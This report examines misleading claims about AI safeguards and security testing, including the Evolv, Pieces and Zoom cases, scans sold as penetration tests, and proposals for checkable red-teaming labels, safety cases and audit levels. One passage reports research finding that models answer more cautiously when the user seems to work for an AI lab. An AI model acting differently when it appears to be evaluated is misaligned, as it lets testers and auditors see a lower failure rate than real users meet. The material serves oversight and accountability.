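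Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) contains the terms, which a court approved on 5 December. Evolv may not make claims about detection, false alarms, testing or any other important aspect of performance without competent and reliable evidence. This restriction covers claims made "by implication" and "through the use of a product name". Evolv's interim chief executive, quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*, said the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness" of the technology.

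Some schools also gained the right to cancel contracts made between April 2022 and June 2023. The right did not extend to schools that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, had bought 15 or more scanners, or had ordered more after using the first ones for over 45 days. The order doesn't explain these exclusions, but the FTC and Evolv may have agreed to them because those schools had a chance to see how the scanners performed, so the advertising had less influence on their decisions.

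The settlement documents came before the notices went out, so they do not include the number of schools that cancelled. That number would be useful but imperfect evidence of whether schools act on their beliefs about a scanner, because a school might keep one it no longer believed in if it had no alternative ready.

### An error rate in hospitals

Pieces Technologies sells software that summarises patients' records for hospital staff. According to Fox's *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company*, the company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. A hallucination is a false or misleading output that an AI system presents as fact. At least four large Texas hospitals had been giving the company patient data to summarise.

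The Texas attorney general investigated and said the figure was "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety. According to The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, the company denied this and said it had reported its rate accurately, using an independently developed system that classifies errors by severity, and that the industry has no common system. It also objected that the agreement doesn't mention safety and concerns only how the company reports its hallucination rate. So the two sides disagreed about whether a claim about accuracy was also a claim about safety.

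A product with a low rate of "severe" errors can still have a much higher overall error rate. If one error in 100 counts as severe, a severe error rate of one in 100,000 means an overall error rate of one in 1,000. Assuming the rate is per summary, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors before they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000.

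The settlement, reached in 2024, included no fine, and Texas never had to prove in court that the company's number was wrong. Pieces must define any metric it advertises, explain how the metric was calculated, and tell customers about known or reasonably knowable risks. A hospital can now learn what "severe" means before it relies on the number. Rangel (2024) says in *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* that the terms run to 2029, with periodic monitoring by the state.

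### Vague praise and testable claims

Mufarrige (2026), who directs the FTC's consumer protection bureau, set out the legal test in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*. A claim or omission is deceptive if it misleads consumers acting reasonably and is "material", meaning that it affects their choices or conduct. These conditions resemble the belief and action steps in the critics' argument, but an enforcer needs less evidence than a scientist would. An enforcer can usually win by showing that a claim was *likely* to mislead consumers and affect their choices or conduct, without measuring how many people it misled.

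US law has long tolerated puffery, which is exaggerated praise that ordinary buyers don't take seriously, such as "the world's friendliest AI tutor". A statement like "blocks 99% of harmful requests" is a claim of fact. "Safe, with built-in guardrails" is somewhere between the two, so a seller could present it to customers as fact and argue in court that it was puffery.

A claim is much easier for enforcers to judge when it gives a number, because they don't need a survey to find out what buyers think it means. Mufarrige describes the case of Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. According to the FTC's complaint, Workado advertised 98.3% accuracy, although its own tests had found only 53.2% for non-academic writing. At that rate, the tool would make about 28 times as many mistakes on non-academic writing as buyers would expect from the advertised accuracy.

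| Claim | What an enforcer has to establish | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| "98.3% accurate" (Workado) | The measured accuracy | The FTC brought and resolved a case |
| Fewer than one severe error in 100,000 (Pieces) | What counts as severe, then the rate | Settlement without a fine; the company denies wrongdoing |
| "Fully independent" testing (Evolv) | Who designed the test and edited the report | Settlement without an admission |
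| "Autopilot" (Tesla) | What reasonable drivers take the word to mean, then what the car can do | Tesla lost, changed its marketing and sued |
| "A safe, gentle friend" (AI toys) | Whether parents take it as a promise, what risk they would accept, then how the toy behaves | Two senators asked the FTC to investigate |

A claim without numbers can also be tested if its words have a settled technical meaning. "End-to-end encryption" had such a meaning when the FTC acted against the video-call company Zoom. "Red-teamed" has none, and the standard definition of "safe", in Guide 51, allows for some remaining risk. A company could therefore argue that "safe" never meant free of all risk. That defence would be weak for a toy that explains to a small child how to light a match, because few people would tolerate the risk. It would be much stronger for a school chatbot that occasionally lets an insult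 through.

This difference may reward the wrong sellers. Suppose one company tests its filter, finds that it catches 91% of harmful requests and publishes the figure, while another tests nothing and advertises "industry-leading guardrails". If a school later finds that both filters catch only 70%, the first company is in more legal danger because it gave buyers a claim they could check, and a cautious lawyer might advise it to delete the number.

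Sellers can't count on vague wording to protect them, because the "Autopilot" ruling and the Evolv order both cover names and implied claims. A company that publishes a specific figure also has a good defence if it describes its test honestly. If its filter caught 91% of one named set of prompts, that claim is true even if its catch rate in a school is different. The legal risk comes from publishing the number without the test conditions. But the DMV opened its investigation of Tesla in 2021 and didn't reach a decision until late 2025, and few agencies will spend that long on a chatbot company's wording. Comparing vendors' web pages before and after such cases would show whether they added test descriptions or removed their numbers.

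The penalties are also modest. Tesla kept its licences, and Evolv and Pieces paid nothing. Ferguson attributes this partly to a 2021 Supreme Court ruling. The Court held that the provision the FTC later used against Evolv allows only orders about future conduct, so the agency could not use it to make the company return money. Another commissioner thought even the schools' right to cancel went too far. Ferguson supported it but placed it "on the very edge" of the FTC's authority.

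### From a few cases to a market

The number of cases doesn't show how often sellers mislead people. DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving “AI-washing”* (2026) counts three that the FTC had filed since April 2025 over deceptive marketing related to AI. They were against Workado, Air AI, over claims that its system could replace human customer-service staff, and Growth Cave, over claims that its software would "automate nearly 100%" of the work of running an online course. None of the three was about guardrails, red teaming or safety.

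Three cases in less than a year could mean that false claims are rare, or equally that the FTC was busy with other things. Mufarrige describes the agency's priority as "pocketbook issues" and spends much of his speech on rents, delivery fees and subscriptions. Political leadership also affects enforcement. In December 2025, as part of an effort to reassure the industry, the FTC set aside its own 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI tool could write large numbers of customer reviews. The agency had changed its view of the law, although the facts of the case were the same.

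Enforcers also choose cases they expect to win, so they favour claims that involve numbers, internal documents or an injured person. These claims are probably worse than those on the average sales page. But a vague claim that slightly misleads thousands of buyers may never reach an enforcer. These two biases have opposite effects, and the cases don't show which is larger.

Electrek cites a $243 million jury verdict over a fatal crash involving Autopilot as evidence that drivers were misled. The trial concerned only that crash, so the verdict doesn't show whether other Autopilot drivers were misled.

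In December 2025, Ferguson, by then the FTC's chairman, said the agency had found that AI companies' claims are "not infrequently" "wildly inaccurate", as quoted by DLA Piper. This is the closest thing to an official estimate, but he was speaking about the claims the agency had looked at. Estimating the rate across the market would require drawing a random sample of product pages and asking each seller for evidence of its claims. The FTC can legally demand such evidence in its study of chatbot companies, but the study covers only seven firms, all of which the agency picked.

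## How security terms were stretched and repaired in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity firms were selling weak tests under the names of stronger ones years before AI companies began to advertise "red-teamed" products. Their customers, much like a school choosing a chatbot, couldn't judge the quality of what they were buying. Professional bodies and regulators have had longer to try remedies in cybersecurity than they have in AI, and some caused new problems.

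### Scan, penetration test and red-team exercise

A *vulnerability scan* is a mostly automated check of a network's computers for known flaws. In a *penetration test*, a person tries to use such flaws to get past the defences. In cybersecurity, a *red-team exercise* is a staged attack on a whole organisation. The British Standards Institution's *Attack Simulation and Penetration Testing* (2019) notes that the defenders usually don't know the attack is coming.

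If a clinic had an outdated booking system, a scan would report that the software is old and has a known flaw. A penetration tester would use the flaw to reach patients' records and explain how. A red team might ignore the booking system, trick a receptionist into giving away a password, and see whether anyone noticed the intrusion over the following weeks.

| | Vulnerability scan | Penetration test | Red-team exercise |
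|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To list and rank flaws that an attacker might use | To find ways of using flaws to defeat the defences | To see how the organisation copes with a realistic attack |
| Method | Automated tools, with some checking by hand | Work by hand, with tools as an aid | Imitation of a particular kind of attacker, often including deception of staff |
| Time | Seconds to minutes per computer | Days or weeks | Usually longer than a penetration test |

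The first two columns follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015), written for businesses that handle payment cards. These businesses must run vulnerability scans at least every quarter and a penetration test at least once a year. The Council wrote that the difference between the two "still causes confusion within the industry". *Vulnerability Management for PCI DSS*, a set of slides by the Council's product manager Kandyce Young for a later version of the rules, still explains that a penetration test is not a vulnerability scan.

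Some of the confusion over the term "penetration test" arose without any intent to mislead. *The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem* (Knowles, Baron and McGarr, 2016) is based on interviews with 54 people in the British testing market: 32 from providers, 15 clients, and seven from government and industry bodies. Experts disagreed about how much manual checking turns a scan into a penetration test, and about whether the tester has to exploit the flaws. Several providers did not exploit flaws by default, partly because an attack can disrupt a system in use, so a client could buy a "penetration test" in which the tester never tried to break in.

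Other cases are harder to excuse. *Analysis and recommendations for standardization in penetration testing and vulnerability assessment*, an earlier report on the same interviews, lists packaging vulnerability assessments as penetration tests among the "widely cited" problems. One provider called the market a "Wild West", according to Lancaster University's *Ethical hacking industry needs greater professional standards*.

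Sellers still complain about mislabelled security tests. Sophos' *2026 Penetration Testing Buyer’s Guide* warns that many penetration tests are "actually just rebranded automated scans". Wolf & Company's *Whatever Happened Last Time, It Wasn’t a Penetration Test* describes the same substitution at the next level of testing, where a provider sells a penetration test as a red-team exercise. These firms compete with the cheap providers they criticise, and neither counted how often this happens. But many competitors have made the complaint over more than a decade, and it describes a specific practice that a buyer could recognise in a report.

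*Penetration Testing and Low-Cost Freelancing* describes a small experiment in which a security researcher built a login page with two serious flaws that automated tools would miss, then paid seven freelancers between $20 and $400 each to test it. All seven had overwhelmingly positive reviews. Five found neither flaw, a sixth noticed one but misdiagnosed it, and the most expensive correctly identified the other. Two believed they had broken into the server when they had only entered a decoy.

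The researcher had designed the flaws as puzzles, and the performance of seven freelancers at the bottom of the market is weak evidence about established firms. The more interesting result is that customers gave good reviews to testers who mostly ran automated tools and missed serious flaws, presumably because the customers could not tell what the testers had missed.

### Who holds the key

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Many online services encrypt a message on its way to their servers but can read it once it arrives. With end-to-end encryption, only the people communicating have the keys, so the company that carries the message can't read it. The FTC's *Zoom Video Communications, Inc.; Analysis to Aid Public Comment* (2020) uses this definition and says Zoom's video meetings did not meet it because Zoom's servers held the keys.

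According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Zoom had been falsely telling customers since at least June 2016 that their meetings were end-to-end encrypted. Users who moved the cursor over a green padlock during a meeting saw the message "Zoom is using an end to end encrypted connection". Zoom's website promised the feature for "all meetings", and its guides for health-care providers presented it as a way to comply with the law on patient data. The FTC found the claim true only for a product that customers ran on their own servers.

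On 1 April 2020, shortly after journalists exposed Zoom's misuse of the term "end-to-end encryption", its chief product officer apologised. In *The Facts Around Zoom and Encryption for Meetings/Webinars*, Gal (2020) admitted "a discrepancy" between the accepted definition and Zoom's use of the term. He explained that when everyone used Zoom's app and nobody recorded the meeting, the sender's app encrypted the content and nothing decrypted it before it reached the other participants. Zoom seems to have used "end-to-end" to describe the route the encrypted data took. But Zoom also ran the system that managed the keys, so it had the means to decrypt the content.

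In January 2019, Zoom wrote a white paper called "End to End Encryption". As the FTC points out, Zoom told customers in it that only authenticated participants with the key could decrypt a meeting. Zoom's misuse of the term therefore can't be put down to drift, because the company had explained the strong meaning correctly while claiming it for a product that lacked that protection. Gal wrote that the company never intended to deceive anyone, but the FTC did not need to prove intent.

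Zoom also advertised 256-bit keys for meetings but used 128-bit keys. A 128-bit key has far fewer possible values, but 2^128 is still far too many for anyone to try with today's computers. The FTC notes that the US National Security Agency accepted 128-bit keys for material classified "secret", though not for "top secret". The false claim about who held the keys mattered more in practice, because a company that has the key doesn't need to guess it, and neither does an intruder who steals it from the company.

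In July 2019 Zoom had about 600,000 paying customers. About 88% of them were small businesses with ten or fewer employees, few of which could have inspected Zoom's key management. The FTC alleged that encryption affected which service people chose and what they would pay. Its best evidence was a 2017 Zoom blog post that drew on customer feedback to name "end-to-end AES 256 bit encryption" as one reason for the company's growth. The post is some evidence that some customers cared about encryption, but it is weak evidence of how many the claim won over, because it is a seller's account of why customers like its product. Zoom's growth from 10 million daily participants in December 2019 to 300 million in April 2020 is much weaker evidence, since lockdowns would have driven people to video calls anyway.

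The FTC finalised its settlement with Zoom in January 2021 by a vote of three to two. Under the *Decision and Order*, Zoom neither admitted nor denied the allegations, but it may not misrepresent its security features and must have outsiders assess its security programme every two years for 20 years. The assessors must list the evidence they examined and the hours each of them worked, and they may not rely mainly on what Zoom's managers tell them. Zoom must also run quarterly scans and yearly penetration tests. The order treats these as separate duties but defines neither term. How thorough the yearly test has to be will depend on the assessors.

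Commissioner Rohit Chopra voted against the settlement, objecting that small businesses got no refunds, no release from long contracts, and no notice that the advertised protection had been missing (FTC). Honest competitors who had lost sales also got nothing. The majority answered that many users paid nothing or could leave at the end of the month, and that stronger terms would probably have required years of litigation. Both points are reasonable, but only Chopra's remedies would have reached anyone still relying on the old claim.

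The Freedom of the Press Foundation reports that Zoom began to offer real end-to-end encryption in October 2020, the month before the FTC announced its complaint. Unlike Tesla, which ended its dispute in California by dropping a name, Zoom changed its product to fit the term. It could do so because cryptographers agreed on what "end-to-end" required. A company told to make its chatbot fit the word "guardrails" would have no such specification.

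### When a design principle becomes a product label

"Zero trust" is a newer term, and a buyer can't check it by asking a single question. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by NIST as SP 800-207, defines it. Older networks often treated a computer as trustworthy because it was inside the office. Under zero trust, being inside the office gives a computer no extra access. Each time someone requests a file or a service, the system checks who is asking, from which device and for what, and grants only the access the task needs.

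NIST uses "zero trust architecture" to mean an organisation's whole plan for working this way, including its policies and the relationships between its systems. Rose and colleagues describe the change as gradual and say an organisation can't complete it just by replacing its technology. Yet security companies sell individual products under the label. One category, "zero trust network access", consists of tools that connect users to particular applications without opening up the rest of the network.

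If the clinic with the old booking system bought such a tool for staff who work from home, the tool might work exactly as its maker says. But the clinic would still not have zero trust if any computer in the building could open the patient database without further checks.

The name "zero trust" is also misleading if taken literally. The organisation still has to trust the software that decides who gets access, and an attacker who takes control of that software can let anyone in. The label can still be accurate for a product that is part of a zero-trust plan. But like "guardrails" on a sales page, it can give one component the name of a complete arrangement. NIST's text can't show how many buyers mistake one product for the whole plan.

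### Why weak tests can drive out strong ones

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives economists' standard explanation of markets in which buyers can't judge quality. The seller of a used car knows whether it is a "lemon", meaning a bad one, but the buyer doesn't, so the buyer will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price. When they withdraw, the average quality of the cars on sale falls, and the price falls again. Anderson (2001) applied the idea to computer security in *Why Information Security Is Hard*.

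Testing services can work the same way. Suppose a strong penetration test costs a firm $12,000 to carry out and is worth $18,000 to the customer, while a relabelled scan costs $1,000 and is worth $2,000. Sellers call both services penetration tests, and customers can't tell them apart.

If half the tests are strong, the average test is worth $10,000, and a sensible customer won't pay more than that. A firm that does strong tests would lose $2,000 on every job, so it stops offering them or starts selling scans. Once the strong tests are gone, the price falls to $2,000 at most. Customers who would have paid $15,000 for a strong test can no longer buy one, although a firm could have supplied it at a profit.

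If a share *s* of the tests are strong, customers will pay up to 2,000 + 16,000*s* dollars. Strong firms need at least $12,000, so they can stay only if *s* is at least 0.625, or five tests in eight. Even above that level, sellers of scans make a large profit on each job, which attracts more of them and lowers the share of strong tests.

Price can help buyers reject the worst offers, but it can't identify good ones. UHY, an advisory firm, suggested in February 2026 that a quote under $2,000 indicates a rebranded scan, because manual work by experts costs more than that, but a seller could still charge $5,000 for a scan.

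The British interviews suggest that many buyers are in this position. Knowles and colleagues found that clients often could not tell providers apart, even some with official approvals. Providers said clients chose mainly on price. One client complained that "you need to be an expert yourself to buy an expert". Among those asked, 18 providers and five clients wanted consistent terms for the different kinds of test.

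Opinions of the finished reports support the same conclusion. Knowles and colleagues found that the smallest clients were the most satisfied, while larger clients saw more variation in quality. Small clients may need less from a report. But the difference is also what one would expect if it takes expertise to recognize a bad report, because large clients employ more specialists and buy more tests.

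These interviews are limited evidence because they took place in one country more than ten years ago, and providers tended to praise their own reports and condemn everyone else's. The study also recommended more standards, and BSI, which publishes standards, took part in it. The market hasn't collapsed, although the simple model predicts that it would. Large companies knew what they wanted and set strict requirements, so strong tests remained on sale to customers who could recognise them. Buyers without that expertise were the most likely to end up with a weak test, and a school buying a chatbot is more like them than like a large company.

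In *The Market for Silver Bullets*, Grigg (2008) disputed Akerlof's model, in which the seller knows the quality of the car. Grigg argued that a seller of security often doesn't know how good the product is either. Its value depends on what attackers will do, which neither side can observe in advance, so buyers and sellers copy what everyone else does and call it best practice. After a break-in, a manager who bought the usual product is easier to forgive than one who bought something unusual, even if the unusual product was better.

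The two accounts imply different remedies. An informed seller can prove quality by offering a guarantee or letting an outsider inspect the work, so more disclosure should help. A seller who doesn't know the product's quality has little to disclose until someone tests it. Anderson partly agreed. He and Tyler Moore had written in 2006 that vendors often don't know how secure their software is.

Both situations occur in the same market. A firm that relabels a scan knows that it ran a scan, and Zoom knew that it held the keys, so both are examples of lemons. An honest tester who spends two weeks on a system and finds nothing serious is closer to Grigg's case, because neither the tester nor the client knows whether the system is sound or the tester missed something.

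Some buyers may not be deceived. One provider told Knowles and colleagues that clients only want "a tick in the box" and dislike it when a test turns up problems. A business that needs proof of a test for an auditor may prefer a cheap one that finds nothing. Clearer terms wouldn't change what it buys unless the auditor also learned to tell a cheap test from a thorough one. The people who lose out are those who rely on the test, such as patients whose records a clinic holds.

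### Rules that settle what a test includes

The payment-card industry tried to repair the term "penetration test" by adding requirements to it. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, a formal testing method went from recommended to required on 30 June 2015. But Knowles and colleagues noticed that the card rules set no competence requirements for penetration testers, although they allowed only approved vendors to carry out external scans. The PCI Security Standards Council covered testers' qualifications in guidance that businesses did not have to follow.

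The British government went further with CHECK, a scheme for testing public bodies. Testers needed recognised qualifications, and a government agency reviewed their reports. People in the industry credited CHECK and similar private schemes with making the work more professional. However, several clients said that other organisations were deliberately narrowing the scope of their tests because the scheme punished them for what the testers found. An organisation that leaves its worst server out of the test gets a better report but is no safer. This is a drawback of compulsory testing that better-qualified testers can't prevent.

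The meaning of a repaired label can drift again. Britain launched Cyber Essentials, a certificate for basic security, in 2014. A year later, Knowles and colleagues reported that the three bodies running it had each adapted the standard to their own business, which left people unsure when it required a vulnerability assessment.

Banks now work under much more detailed rules. The Bank of England and other British authorities developed CBEST, a framework in which testers base their attack on intelligence about who is likely to target the bank. In 2018 the European Central Bank published TIBER-EU, a similar framework for the European Union. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial institutions that authorities select to undergo such "threat-led" tests, normally at least once every three years.

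| | A "penetration test" on the open market | A threat-led test under TIBER-EU and DORA |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Anyone the client hires | Testers who meet set requirements on skill and independence; the largest banks must use outsiders |
| On which systems | Whatever the client includes | Live systems behind critical functions, in a scope that an authority approves |
| With what intelligence | Often none | A report on likely attackers, from an outside provider |
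| Who knows about it | Depends on the contract | A small control team, but not the defenders |
| Under whose supervision | The client's | A public authority's, from planning to the final attestation |
| How long the attack lasts | Depends on the contract | At least twelve weeks |

A seller would struggle to pass off a scan as one of these tests. The frameworks also address the trouble with CHECK. An authority has to approve the scope, so a bank can't quietly leave out its weakest system, and TIBER-EU tests have no pass or fail result, which gives the bank less reason to hide problems.

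These are reasons to expect better tests, but there is little evidence that the rules have produced them. The Bank of England's *STAR-FS Penetration Test Report Specification* (2024) provides a standard report for a related British scheme, with the stated aim of making reports more consistent, but does not measure whether they have become so. Counting the flaws that testers find wouldn't show whether tests have improved either, because the count could rise through better testing or through weaker security at the banks. Researchers could learn more by planting the same flaws in several copies of a system and having testers from inside and outside the scheme look for them, as in the experiment with freelancers but on a larger scale.

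The drawbacks are easier to see. A test attack on live systems can interrupt payments or damage data, and DORA requires banks to control that risk. Twelve weeks of skilled work is expensive, and few people can do it. CREST, a British professional body, estimated that its "Certified" testers need 10,000 hours of experience, or about five years of full-time work. It ranks its qualifications for intelligence-led tests above that level. Such a test might make sense for a bank whose failure would hurt millions of people, but it would cost far more than most schools spend on a chatbot.

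### How far the comparison with AI holds

The Zoom case is a poor model for most disputes over AI guardrails. An engineer can establish whether the provider holds the encryption key by examining how a meeting works. The answer is the same whatever people say in the meeting, whereas a chatbot's failure rate depends on what people ask. The same filter may stop nearly every violent message and miss most dangerous advice about dieting, so nobody can settle whether it "works" by inspecting one component.

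The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because Zoom's protection also depended on circumstances. Gal explained that the encryption could not cover someone who joined by ordinary telephone, and that recording a meeting brought in another part of Zoom's system. Even with a perfect key system, "end-to-end encryption for all meetings" would have been false for some meetings. Still, a company can list such exceptions on one page, which it can't do for every wording that gets past a filter.

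Penetration testing is a closer match for what AI developers call red teaming. Both are open-ended searches that depend on the tester's skill and the time allowed. They differ mainly in how easily the flaws they find can be fixed. Sinha and colleagues point out that programmers can often repair an ordinary software flaw with a small change to the code. The tester can then repeat the attack and confirm that it fails. Many weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. Researchers have studied images altered to fool AI classifiers for over a decade but have made little progress on making the classifiers robust. A developer may stop a chatbot from answering one harmful prompt while many rewordings of it still work, so "tested and fixed" is a weaker assurance for an AI model than for ordinary software.

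Sinha and colleagues also give examples of security flaws that haven't been fully fixed. Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors, has no general fix, and the protocol that directs traffic across the internet is insecure but too widely used to replace. Engineers block the attacks they know about and add further layers of defence. Cybersecurity firms therefore have experience describing protection they know is incomplete, though they don't always acknowledge this in their brochures.

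The British interviews suggest that some standards are practical even when attacks change quickly, as they do in both fields, although AI companies could cite the pace of change as a reason not to standardise anything. Testers strongly opposed any new standard for individual skills, because techniques change too quickly for a written document to keep up. But many of them wanted standard names for the services and more consistent reports. TIBER-EU likewise sets rules for who takes part and who supervises them, and leaves the choice of attack to the testers. Such rules can still apply when a new type of jailbreak appears. The three-year cycle would suit AI products less well, since a company may replace the model behind a chatbot several times between two tests.

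Grigg's objection probably has more force for AI than for the products he had in mind. Zoom could have corrected its claim at any time by asking its own engineers. The maker of a homework chatbot may sincerely believe that its filter works and know no more than the school does about how often it will fail with real pupils. Punishing that company for hiding what it knows would achieve little, because it does not yet know the failure rate.

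## Ways of stating protection so that it can be checked

A company that doesn't know how often its chatbot's filter fails can run a test and print the result. Suppose it has been selling a homework chatbot as "red-teamed, with built-in guardrails for safe use". After two weeks of testing, it could replace that line with this one:

> From 5 to 16 October 2026, two testers from outside the company each spent 50 hours using Homework Helper 3.2 through a pupil account, trying to get dangerous dieting advice and other pupils' data. Of 400 requests for dieting advice, 24 got a harmful reply (6%; 95% interval 4–9%). No data leaked in 1,600 conversations. A permission check limits access to school records, and a filter checks replies. The filter is off in teacher accounts and works only in English. We did not test for bullying or test conversations longer than 20 messages. If your pupils ask for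 dangerous dieting advice 200 times a year, you can expect about 12 harmful replies. The filter does not flag what it misses, so staff should read a sample of conversations. These results no longer apply once we change the model or the filter.

The product and its numbers are invented. The statement drops the word "safe", as ISO/IEC's Guide 51 would advise. The interval of 4–9% allows for the limited number of requests, so the 12 expected replies could easily be 8 or 18. As with Chatbot B, 1,600 conversations would very probably reveal a leak that occurs once in 500, though finding no leaks doesn't prove that there are none.

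A school that had assumed one dieting request in 100 would get through can now see that six in 100 did in the test. The new line brings the school's belief closer to the truth only if the figures are sound and someone reads them. Researchers have proposed four ways to supply or check such information.

### Questions before, during and after a test

Feffer and colleagues turned the recommendations in their 2024 critique into a bank of questions for people who run red-teaming exercises. The Homework Helper label has answers to only some of them.

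| Stage | What the organisers should answer | What the label leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Which version will they test, and which guardrails does it already have? Which weakness are they looking for, and why that one? How much risk is acceptable? What counts as success? | Why the company chose these two harms, and what failure rate it would accept |
| During | Who is on the team, and what might they overlook? What are their incentives, instructions, time and access? Do their resources match a real attacker's? | The testers' skills, pay and instructions |
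| After | Who can read the report, and why are any details missing? What did the exercise cost? Who will fix the problems, and how will anyone know that the fix works? | The cost, and any fixes |

The missing instructions are a serious gap because the 2026 review of red-teaming instructions found that changing the instructions can affect results almost as much as changing the model.

Feffer and colleagues also want reports to name significant risks that the testers knowingly left out. Of all the items in a report, this one would probably do the most to correct readers who overestimate the protection. A head teacher who reads "red-teamed" may assume that somebody tested for bullying. If nobody did, one short sentence on the label saying so would correct that assumption.

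But the bank doesn't specifically call for a failure rate or its uncertainty, so a company could answer every question and a school still couldn't estimate how many harmful replies to expect. Feffer and colleagues left evaluating the bank to future research, so their paper provides no evidence that it improves tests or readers' understanding of them.

### Saying what kind of control it is

The white paper on guardrails from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy draws on safety engineering, which ranks controls by how reliable they are. A ranking for an AI product could start with conventionally engineered limits, which hold whatever the model does, and continue down to hybrid measures, which combine ordinary software with an AI model's judgement. The examples here apply that idea to Homework Helper.

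| Kind of control | Example | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional design that removes the hazard | The chatbot has no connection to school records | Someone connects it later |
| Conventional limit on access | The database releases only the records of the pupil who has logged in | Someone sets the permissions wrongly |
| Hybrid measure | An AI classifier scores each reply, and ordinary software withholds those above a threshold | The classifier gives a harmful reply a low score |

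A written instruction to the model would come below all three, since nothing enforces it.

Naming the kind of control would help a buyer predict how the protection might fail. Homework Helper's two results are less surprising once the reader knows that a permission check protects the records, while a classifier has to recognise bad dieting advice. The classifier is harder to check fully because nobody can test every way of asking for a crash diet, whereas an engineer can often check every permission on a list.

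The ranking doesn't include failure rates, though, so two hybrid filters may rank the same even if one misses 6% of harmful replies and the other 60%. The highest-ranked control may also make the product useless. Homework Helper could rule out dieting questions by letting pupils choose only from prewritten exercises, but then they couldn't ask about their own essays. Factories have long used ranked controls, but that doesn't show that a teacher would understand such a ranking on a product page.

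### A claim and everything it depends on

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, for a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm.

The main claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, doesn't raise this risk above a threshold. The developer chooses the threshold first, as Khlaaf and West want. The main claim depends on three narrower ones: that the assistant could add substantially to the risk in only one way, that the safeguards and procedures keep this risk below the threshold, and that the safeguards stay in place.

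Those claims rest on others that are easier to test. For example, the developer claims that its red team is more competent than the average novice who would misuse the assistant. Its evidence is that it hired testers with a record of evading safeguards, paid them large sums for succeeding, and chose people with no shares in the company.

The same structure works for a smaller claim, such as "Homework Helper gives harmful dieting advice in response to no more than 9% of pupils' requests for it". This depends on at least four others:

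- The 400 test requests resemble what pupils ask.
- The testers were at least as persistent as pupils.
- The model treats testers and pupils alike.
- Schools use the version and settings that the testers used.

The third is harder to establish than it looks. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko describes an August 2026 report by the nonprofit laboratory Transluce that leading models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. When the researchers changed the user's apparent identity but kept the task the same, the models tended to answer more cautiously if the user seemed to work for an AI laboratory. The effects were small on average, but a professional tester could still see a lower failure rate than a pupil would. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field."

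A safety case narrows the gap for a regulator or expert buyer who looks for the weakest supporting claim, but it can't make that claim any stronger. Much of the evidence in the example by Clymer and colleagues is "expert assessment", and they describe their risk calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. A head teacher might find the length of a safety case reassuring and never notice this. The example shows what a safety case could look like, but its developer is imaginary, so it can't show whether a real safety case would have prevented harm or corrected anyone's beliefs.

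### Audits with a stated depth

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. Each level indicates how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion.

| Level | What the auditor sees | Example of a conclusion | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off, and a few internal documents, usually over some weeks | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to bring out, and any deliberate concealment |
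| 2, moderate | Part of the system's inner workings, test logs, records of decisions and interviews with staff, over months | The company's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample, hidden training of models and sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Every model, the training data and relevant internal messages, over years | The company has not trained any undisclosed model above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring equipment, or collusion among several parties |
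| 4, very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware and premises, continuously, with unannounced inspections | The company is keeping to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that auditors had already tried the first level, that the second could be ready by mid-2026, and that the third looked very difficult and the fourth infeasible. The early trials show that outsiders can do the audits, but they don't show that customers understand the results.

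The levels would narrow the gap if sellers always printed them beside a specific conclusion. "Audited at Level 1: no working cyberattacks found in three weeks" is much harder to misread than "independently audited". At Level 1, auditors largely take the company's word for what they can't test. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that such work wouldn't count as an audit under some other industries' standards.

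An AI Assurance Level describes confidence in an auditor's conclusion, not how safe the product is. An auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are terrible. Someone who saw only "Level 3" on one product and "Level 1" on another might well choose the wrong one. The name is also ambiguous, because someone had already used "AI Assurance Level" with a very different meaning, and its abbreviation, AAL, also stands for "Authenticator Assurance Level".

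They also want an audit to list the conditions under which its findings remain valid, because a company may change its model or software so often that a correct conclusion becomes misleading within days or weeks. The last sentence of the Homework Helper label gives such conditions in a simple form.

Current commitments are much vaguer. On 29 September 2026 the White House released a voluntary accord on AI safeguards that six companies signed, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord calls for outside auditors or evaluators but doesn't define who qualifies or what makes them independent, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality, and customers might mistake a narrow finding for a broad endorsement. Desai runs a firm that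 sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but the argument is sound, and "independently assessed" could come to be used as loosely as "red-teamed".

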